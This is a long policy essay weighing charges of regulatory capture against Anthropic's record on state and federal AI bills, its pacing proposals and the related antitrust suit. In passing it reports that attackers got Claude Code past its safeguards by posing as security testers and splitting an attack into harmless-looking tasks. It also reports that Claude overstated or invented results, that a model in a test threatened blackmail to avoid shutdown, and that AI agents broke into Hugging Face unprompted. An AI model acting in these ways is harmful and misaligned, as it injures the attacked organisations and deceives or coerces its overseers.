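The fiercest dispute about accuracy began on November 13, 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about thirty companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers told Claude it was helping a security firm test defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then scanned networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data.

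Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. That figure measures how much of the work Claude did more than how much control it had. In one example Anthropic gave, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic admitted that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. A day after publication, the company corrected its claim of "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

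Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded by calling for tougher regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture." The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence."

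Some security experts shared LeCun's doubts about the quality of the study. Reports of this kind usually list web addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders look for the same attackers. Anthropic published none, and a security specialist known as djnn complained that little in the report could be verified. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group said in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) that he refused to believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the operation looked more like advanced automation under human direction than true autonomy.

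Other specialists thought the critics had overlooked what mattered. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the individual attacks were trivial, but that having an AI largely run the sequence was new and scary. Rob T. Lee accepted Anthropic's account almost entirely in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. His opinion carries some weight because he is head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. But he relied largely on Anthropic's testimony to Congress and repeated a requests-per-second figure that the company had already corrected.

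Later evidence supports the general warning more than it supports the report. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, cites a rise in AI agents' success rate on Cybench, Stanford's cybersecurity test, from 5 to 96 percent in about two years. Later, in the Hugging Face break-in, AI models penetrated a real company's systems though no one had told them to attack it. Neither fact confirms the 80 to 90 percent figure, which still depends on Anthropic's own records.

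LeCun's claim about the purpose of the report is much less convincing. The attackers had used a closed model, which customers can reach only through a company's service, so the incident gave little reason to prefer closed models. Anthropic recommended better detection, stronger safeguards and more sharing of information about threats. At a House hearing in December, its witness Logan Graham asked for faster safety testing of models and a ban on selling high-performance chips to China, according to CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*. He did not ask for a ban on open models, and neither did Amodei when he set out the company's position on them in July 2026. Amodei did want mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with smaller developers exempt. Mishcon de Reya thought a rich laboratory could handle those tests more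 easily than a small open-source team. That is a reasonable worry about competition, but putting small teams at a disadvantage is much less severe than regulating open models out of existence.

LeCun had interests of his own. He had worked at Meta, which had released open models for years, and after leaving he founded AMI Labs, an open-source AI company that raised €1 billion, according to TechCentral.ie.

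### What the state bills were about

Counts of state AI bills vary widely depending on what they include. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted only the 210 that could affect how private companies build or use AI. Of these, 2.9 percent were classed as bills on frontier or foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that companies like Anthropic make. Another 5.4 percent were in a separate "AI safety" category, bringing the total to about one bill in twelve. Government use of AI, high-risk automated decisions and AI-generated content each made up a larger share.

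The share is even smaller among bills that became law. Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* identifies two AI safety laws from that year, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Those two laws equal a little over 1 percent of Babwah Brennen's total.

By March 20, 2026, state legislators had introduced over 800 more AI bills that year, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). By July 1, states had enacted 109 AI laws. Only Illinois was close to adding a full frontier safety law, while Connecticut had adopted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, were the most common subject, with more than 100 bills and 14 new laws.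 Engine, a startup advocacy group, also described chatbots, children and high-risk uses as the focus of state legislation in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe don't explain most of this activity. Gluck and colleagues attribute the interest in chatbots to lawsuits and well-publicized incidents, including the suicide of a Florida teenager whose mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI. The growth also began before Amodei's jobs forecast. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 86 bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025. Democrats introduced more than three quarters of the 2025 bills in Gluck and colleagues' count, but Republicans introduced nearly 41 percent of those that governors signed.

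### Who started the frontier bills

Sacks could reply that he cared mainly about the few bills on frontier models. Anthropic was more involved in those, but other people started the best-documented ones.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which often means they proposed or helped draft it. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organization. Anthropic asked for changes months after the bill appeared. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

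Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, and he expanded it after that report. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, late in its passage. Cuéllar, one of the expert group's three leaders, later became an Anthropic trustee, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic steered the report. He joined the Trust after SB 53 had become law, and Newsom had just vetoed a stricter bill when he chose the group.

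In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in 2025. Like SB 53, it revived parts of SB 1047 in a narrower form. Both bills had passed their legislatures before Anthropic published the cyberattack report, so the report could at most have influenced the New York governor's decision to sign.

Illinois's SB 315 is harder to judge. Babwah Brennen describes it as a frontier safety bill that adds yearly outside audits to the requirements in California and New York. Illinois legislators introduced a similar bill, HB 3506, in 2025, before SB 53 became law. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have originated the idea, but it could still have helped with the 2026 text.

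Anthropic had also warned about AI before any of these bills existed. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI might soon help people make biological weapons, and legislators may well have listened. But by then he and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm later sponsored SB 1047, organized the statement. Krishnan's theory of a broad safety movement fits this history better than Sacks's theory of a single company.

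The influence of Anthropic's warnings is easier to trace in Washington. Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, repeatedly cited the cyberattack report in a letter demanding answers from the executive branch, and the House hearing examined the same attack. Axios reported that Anthropic planned to talk to lawmakers about self-improving AI after its June 2026 paper. The warnings reach policymakers, as Anthropic intends, but this federal attention doesn't show that they produced the state bills.

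Anthropic was therefore not "principally responsible" for the state bills as a whole, and the phrase overstates its part even in the frontier bills. The company contributed most clearly to SB 53, by proposing the small-company exemption early and endorsing the bill. It also opposed the federal moratorium, but the Senate's lopsided vote against the moratorium did not depend on Anthropic. Without the company, Wiener would probably still have written both of his bills, though SB 53 might have had a harder time becoming law.

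## Anthropic's record on SB 1047, SB 53 and later state bills

If Anthropic has used state law to hold back its rivals, the changes it asked legislators to make to their bills should show it. Its best-documented requests concern Senator Wiener's two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered only very large models. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that someone had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning (training further on new data).

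Wiener wanted to prevent what the bill called "critical harm." The term included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an AI system that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count.

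Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and build the ability to promptly shut everything down, including the training run and every copy it controlled. The limit to copies it controlled mattered for open-weight models, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the attorney general the full one on request.

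The developer could not release the trained model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, the developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have duties too, such as assessing whether a customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model intended to train one.

Earlier, stricter versions of SB 1047 would have created a Division of Frontier Models inside the state's Government Operations Agency to oversee developers' risk assessments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They would also have let the state sue a developer for large penalties if its safety protocol fell short of the required standard, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement," and it became the company's main objection.

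### The letters of July and August 2024

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form." It promised to support the bill if legislators accepted all its amendments, and said it might do so if they accepted only some.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such policy in the industry, was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic feared that a new state agency would legally require the wrong practices. It proposed that the state require developers to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but not dictate the plan's contents. If a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused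 the model.

The amended bill left committee in mid-August. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) described it to Newsom as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill."

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | The division was gone, but the Government Operations Agency had some of its powers |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Much narrower enforcement, though the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm |
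| Consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging its liability | Included |
| Drop the customer checks for computing providers | Still there |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | Still broad |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Still 72 hours |

Amodei, who signed the August letter, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was "not certain of this." He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill in the letter. He thought companies like his could feasibly comply, but he still worried about the court orders and about the rules for auditors, which he found ambiguous.

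Some later accounts leave out the second letter. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, wrote that Anthropic "publicly opposed" SB 1047 and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. The comparison of the two bills is fair, but "opposed" misdescribes Anthropic's final position on SB 1047. Anthropic declined to support the July text, asked for large changes, got about half of them and then narrowly favoured the bill. Calling it a champion of the bill would be equally wrong.

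The requests were mixed. Some, such as a higher threshold before a fine-tuned model counted as a new one, would have spared small developers. Others would mainly have helped Anthropic and similar companies, for instance by giving them more time to report incidents and exposing them to fewer whistleblowers. The liability proposal would have made developers answerable for catastrophes their customers caused, which is an odd proposal from a company that only wants a weak law. A cynic could answer that this liability would cost nothing until a catastrophe happened, and that a company responsible for mass casualties might be bankrupt anyway.

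### The veto and the argument about who overreached

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic's amendments did not address that objection, and the company had wanted the bill to focus on the largest developers.

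In early December 2026, Amodei gave his own history of the state bills in a long reply on X to a critic who campaigns for stronger AI rules. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, translates the reply in full. Amodei wrote that SB 1047 had no chance of becoming law in its original form. He said that the large AI companies hated it and that Anthropic, with about 500 employees, was too small to count. He judged that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one of the large companies could be persuaded to become neutral.

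Amodei looked for a compromise on SB 1047. By his account, he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafted several alternative structures, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and tried to persuade other companies to drop their opposition. Those companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic refused to make further concessions, and Amodei called the governor to repeat its cautious support. He says an investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. He also read about the economics of interest groups to test the charge of regulatory capture, and concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes essentially no sense. His conclusion is weak evidence because he is among the accused, but the rest of his account is consistent with Anthropic's letters.

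Amodei thinks safety advocates unintentionally helped create the lasting anti-regulation coalition of 2025 and 2026 by pushing too strong a bill and turning it into a factional fight on social media.

Some evidence supports his view that the bill was in trouble. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. On August 19, a group of Wiener's fellow Democrats in Congress acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The governor vetoed even the softened bill, so he is very unlikely to have signed the original.

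Opposition to SB 1047 wasn't as uniform as Amodei remembers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then about a year old, said publicly that California should probably pass it. The bill also passed both chambers, which suggests it had a real chance of becoming law.

The bill's defenders also dispute that it overreached. Mowshowitz argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that the final version mainly added transparency to existing law, by requiring developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. If he is right, the industry fought a moderate bill as though it were an extreme one, and advocates could not have avoided the fight by asking for less. SB 53 gives this view some support, because trade groups opposed it too, even though it had no shutdown requirement and created no new regulator. Amodei could answer that SB 1047 had already turned them against such bills. He was unusually well placed to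 judge the backlash, but his theory about it remains a guess, because nobody can know how the industry would have reacted to a milder bill in 2024.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 leaves most safety decisions to the developer and requires it to disclose them. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

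When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally, including those it never releases to the public.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. As that clause is worded, if a foreign government stole a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

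SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports of violations and of specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million. Under SB 1047, according to Mowshowitz's guide, a developer's fine for a first violation that led to harm would have been 10 percent of what it spent on computing to train the model, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just above SB 1047's threshold, those fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

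### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, five days before the final vote, though it still wanted a federal standard. It preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it thought had plagued SB 1047. It also said the law would formalise what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did, and would remove the temptation to disclose less in order to compete.

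Anthropic's support for a law requiring what it already did invites suspicion, but it is weak evidence of an attempt to hurt rivals, because by Anthropic's own account its biggest rivals had similar practices. The rule would place the greatest burden on a large developer that published little.

Anthropic also asked that developers give more detail about their tests and safeguards, that regulators have power to update the rules, and that lawmakers watch whether the computing threshold missed some powerful models. The second request is notable because, the year before, Anthropic had asked California to drop a proposed regulator.

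An August version of SB 53 still required annual independent audits, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, but the enacted law does not. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying. Anthropic is part of that industry, which raises the question of whether it helped weaken the bill.

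In October 2026, Amodei replied to a list of complaints from the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, writing that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor." Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In December, Amodei added that Anthropic had produced a tougher draft early on, which became one of the inputs to the bill, and that Wiener had to compromise to get at least one other large AI company to take a neutral position.

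He has not shown the draft in either post, and the public endorsement does not mention the audits. On the other hand, the September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee fits his story better than the alternative. It lists Anthropic in support, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress in opposition, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless the bill was amended. The five opposing groups had an obvious reason to want a weaker text. Wiener, quoted in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, said it could be hard to tell where many AI companies would come down on safety, but "never Anthropic," though sponsors tend to flatter their supporters in the week of a vote.

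SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report incidents, the period Anthropic requested in 2024, and its whistleblower rules also moved closer to what Anthropic wanted. Other companies probably wanted the same things, so the match doesn't show whose request succeeded. Still, Anthropic can't attribute every softening of the law to others.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the California Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8 on September 13. The bill became law on September 29.

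### Does the law exempt companies under $500 million?

The statute doesn't fully support Amodei's claim, in his October 2025 statement, that SB 53 exempts smaller companies.

It has two categories. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report on internal use. But every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must:

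- publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company;
- report critical safety incidents on the same deadlines as everyone else;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A well-funded start-up with no revenue could have duties under SB 53, but they are light. A competent employee could probably write the required report in an afternoon, and the ban on false statements does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Amodei's claim is therefore true only of the expensive parts of the law.

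SB 53 may affect more small companies over time. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both a computing threshold and a training cost of $100 million. SB 53 kept the computing threshold but dropped the cost requirement, so as computing gets cheaper, companies with less money will be able to exceed the threshold. The statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but changing them would take another law.

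### New York, Illinois and beyond

Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Clark wrote on X that the company had no official position, and he worried that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic welcomed the law after Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version in December, and urged Congress to build on it. By then the act had lost its audit requirement, after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

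Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. It is the first American law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares SB 315 with the California and New York laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
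|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost after harm, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315, while NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The trade groups said audits were premature because no certified auditors or agreed safety standards existed. Anthropic had made a similar argument to California in 2024 about standards in general, so the company had either changed its mind or decided the field had matured.

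Anthropic also helped shape the bill's text. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* lists it with the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI and Senate Republicans as a source of requests and recommendations for the May amendments. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, protected proprietary information, added transparency requirements and moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. The extra year suits developers, but the article doesn't attribute individual changes, and giving auditors a year to learn the work is not unreasonable. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House unanimously, according to WAND's *AI regulation*.

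Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing the Illinois law, which he calls the strongest of its kind in the country. "Strongest" is fair, but the law's audit is modest because the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own published framework, not whether the framework is good or the model is safe. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights pointed out that some companies' frameworks are so vague that nobody could audit them meaningfully.

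A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks from the models themselves. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal had put Anthropic at odds with other big tech firms. Amodei lists Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana among the states where Anthropic has pushed for bills stronger than SB 53, so the company presumably supported the proposal. None of those campaigns had produced a full frontier safety law by mid-2026. He argues that passing SB 53 as a first law made them possible. Advocates who disliked the compromises in California could reasonably reply that Illinois got its audits by holding firm.

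### Which kind of capture would this be?

A company seeking an entry barrier should want a regulator with wide discretion over who may compete, as the airlines had in the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 2024 California proposed a much less powerful regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and Anthropic asked the state not to create it, warning that it might end up harming start-ups and independent developers. Anthropic also wanted to keep the $100 million threshold and let the state raise it, and it proposed an early version of the small-company exemption in SB 53. These are poor choices for a company trying to keep newcomers out, and they are the strongest evidence in the state record against Sacks's version of the charge.

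The corrosive version of the charge fits Anthropic's record in 2024 better. Anthropic asked for less enforcement before harm occurred, fewer protected whistleblowers and slower reporting, all of which would have constrained it less. Someone who had read only the July letter could reasonably suspect Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to weaken a safety bill. But a company with that aim could more easily have joined the rest of the industry in opposing SB 1047 outright. Anthropic instead became more favorable to the bill in August, after getting only half of what it wanted. It later supported audits in Illinois, along with the 72-hour deadline it had once tried to remove, which is also hard to explain if it wanted weak rules.

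A more worrying possibility is that Anthropic's support for regulation has grown with its ability to pay for compliance. It wanted light rules when it had 500 employees and accepts heavier ones now that it is much larger. The costs might then fall harder on a developer that has just crossed $500 million in revenue than on Anthropic. The timing fits this suspicion, but Amodei had anticipated the change in the August 2024 letter, writing that prescriptive rules could make more sense "in as little as 2-3 years," once the industry had established better practices. Illinois enacted its audit requirement a little under two years later.

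## What Anthropic asked of Congress

Throughout its state campaigns, Anthropic said it would prefer a single federal standard. But its first big fight in Washington was against a proposal to restrain the states without setting one.

### The moratorium and later attempts at preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed no frontier AI law, so the moratorium would have left companies like Anthropic with almost no AI-specific rules at any level of government.

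Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium. On June 5 Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, opening with a test in which Claude had threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish how they test their models, and was willing to let such a standard supersede state laws. The article pairs a frightening story with a request for rules, which is roughly the method Sacks later accused Anthropic of using. But the moratorium would have freed Anthropic from state safety laws for a decade, and a company that wanted weak rules could have kept quiet.

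The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. Anthropic was one of many opponents, who included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

The administration kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, leaked in draft the month before, telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House still needed Congress, where a parallel push had stalled by early December. The White House and its allies in Congress tried again in June 2026. That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state frontier-AI laws with federal rules. They introduced it in July.

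### From disclosure to binding tests

Anthropic's requests grew stricter over the same period. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained why the company had at first asked only for transparency, both federally and in the states. He repeated its 2024 argument that it was too early to know which detailed rules would work. Lawmakers could write narrower, tougher rules later, once developers' disclosures had made the risks clearer.

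By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding weaknesses in software had alarmed the security world. He compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The legislative proposal that Anthropic released with the essay, its Advanced AI Framework, had these main elements:

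- A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favouritism.
- The testers would be either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.
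- Developers would have to protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

Sacks had said in March that Anthropic wanted a federal "permissioning regime" for chips and models. Anthropic had not publicly requested one at the time. The June proposal included much of such a regime, at least for models, because a government that can block a release effectively has a say over every release.

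Anthropic's framework would let the government stop a model only for one of four safety reasons, and a newcomer that passed the tests could compete. The Civil Aeronautics Board, by contrast, could reject an airline because it thought a route already had enough carriers, and it kept new airlines off the main routes for decades. Officials might still abuse their power under Anthropic's framework, and this comparison doesn't account for what the tests would cost a newcomer.

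### The two essays on pacing

On September 12, 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in AI capabilities. One reason he gave was that AI had been helping to build its successors since roughly the summer, and progress had sped up drastically. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei conceded that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

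He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its export controls on China. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

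The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and resistance from Trump among the obstacles to slowing down.

Amodei set out what he wanted in law on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. There are five measures:

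1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit the models. The government could block releases and also internal training and use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
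4. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend the period substantially.
5. The law would set capability thresholds, and a developer could not train or deploy a model beyond them without matching gains in safety and security.

The fourth measure, the waiting period, is the most unusual. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumed, generously, that it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. His median estimate was that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland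 says, but they suggest a modest delay. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter waiting period of 14 days.

### Would a coordinated slowdown be a cartel?

Companies that agree with rivals to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, whatever their reasons. Amodei acknowledged in the first essay that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging, and will require government support." He thought companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

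Six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege that the companies violated the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged victims are the companies' paying subscribers.

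The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. Amodei wrote that a waiver would be needed. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's concern about the law as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

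They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that they could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. That ruling makes Amodei's request for a waiver look like ordinary legal caution. The companies would do better to dispute that they agreed to anything. Saying that everyone should slow down is not the same as agreeing on a speed, and Anthropic could admit embedded evaluators without anyone else's consent. Lehane's remark weakens this defence, because several weeks of joint work is hard to dismiss as executives happening to share an opinion.

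The economic objection is more serious than the lawsuit. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A cartel also lets each member relax because the others have promised to. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei might be sincere but observed that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed their own way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership.

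A cartel also needs to keep outsiders from taking its customers. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's, so a long slowdown would let Chinese developers catch up unless something held them back. His plan includes export controls for that purpose. Their inclusion is little evidence of the motive behind the plan. A suspicious reader will see leading companies agreeing to slow down while the government restrains their competitors, but anyone who sincerely wanted to slow a dangerous technology would also have to restrain developers who hadn't agreed to slow down.

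The cartel objection is much weaker if Congress sets the pace. A statutory waiting period requires no agreement between rivals, so it needs no waiver, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together even for a law that reduces competition. All five measures in the November essay are proposals for legislation. The public would then depend on what the legislation contained, and Anthropic had already shown Congress one version.

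### The bill that leaked in October

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. A company spokesperson defended the contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft infuriated many safety advocates who might have welcomed a bill from Anthropic.

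Under Anthropic's leaked bill, as described by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

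These figures match the ones in California's SB 53, where they define the dangers that a developer must assess and disclose, so a high figure means less reporting. In the draft they define when the government may step in, so a high figure means that a dangerous model stays on the market. The word "imminent" makes it even harder to intervene, because officials might have good evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen, yet be unable to show that anyone was about to do it.

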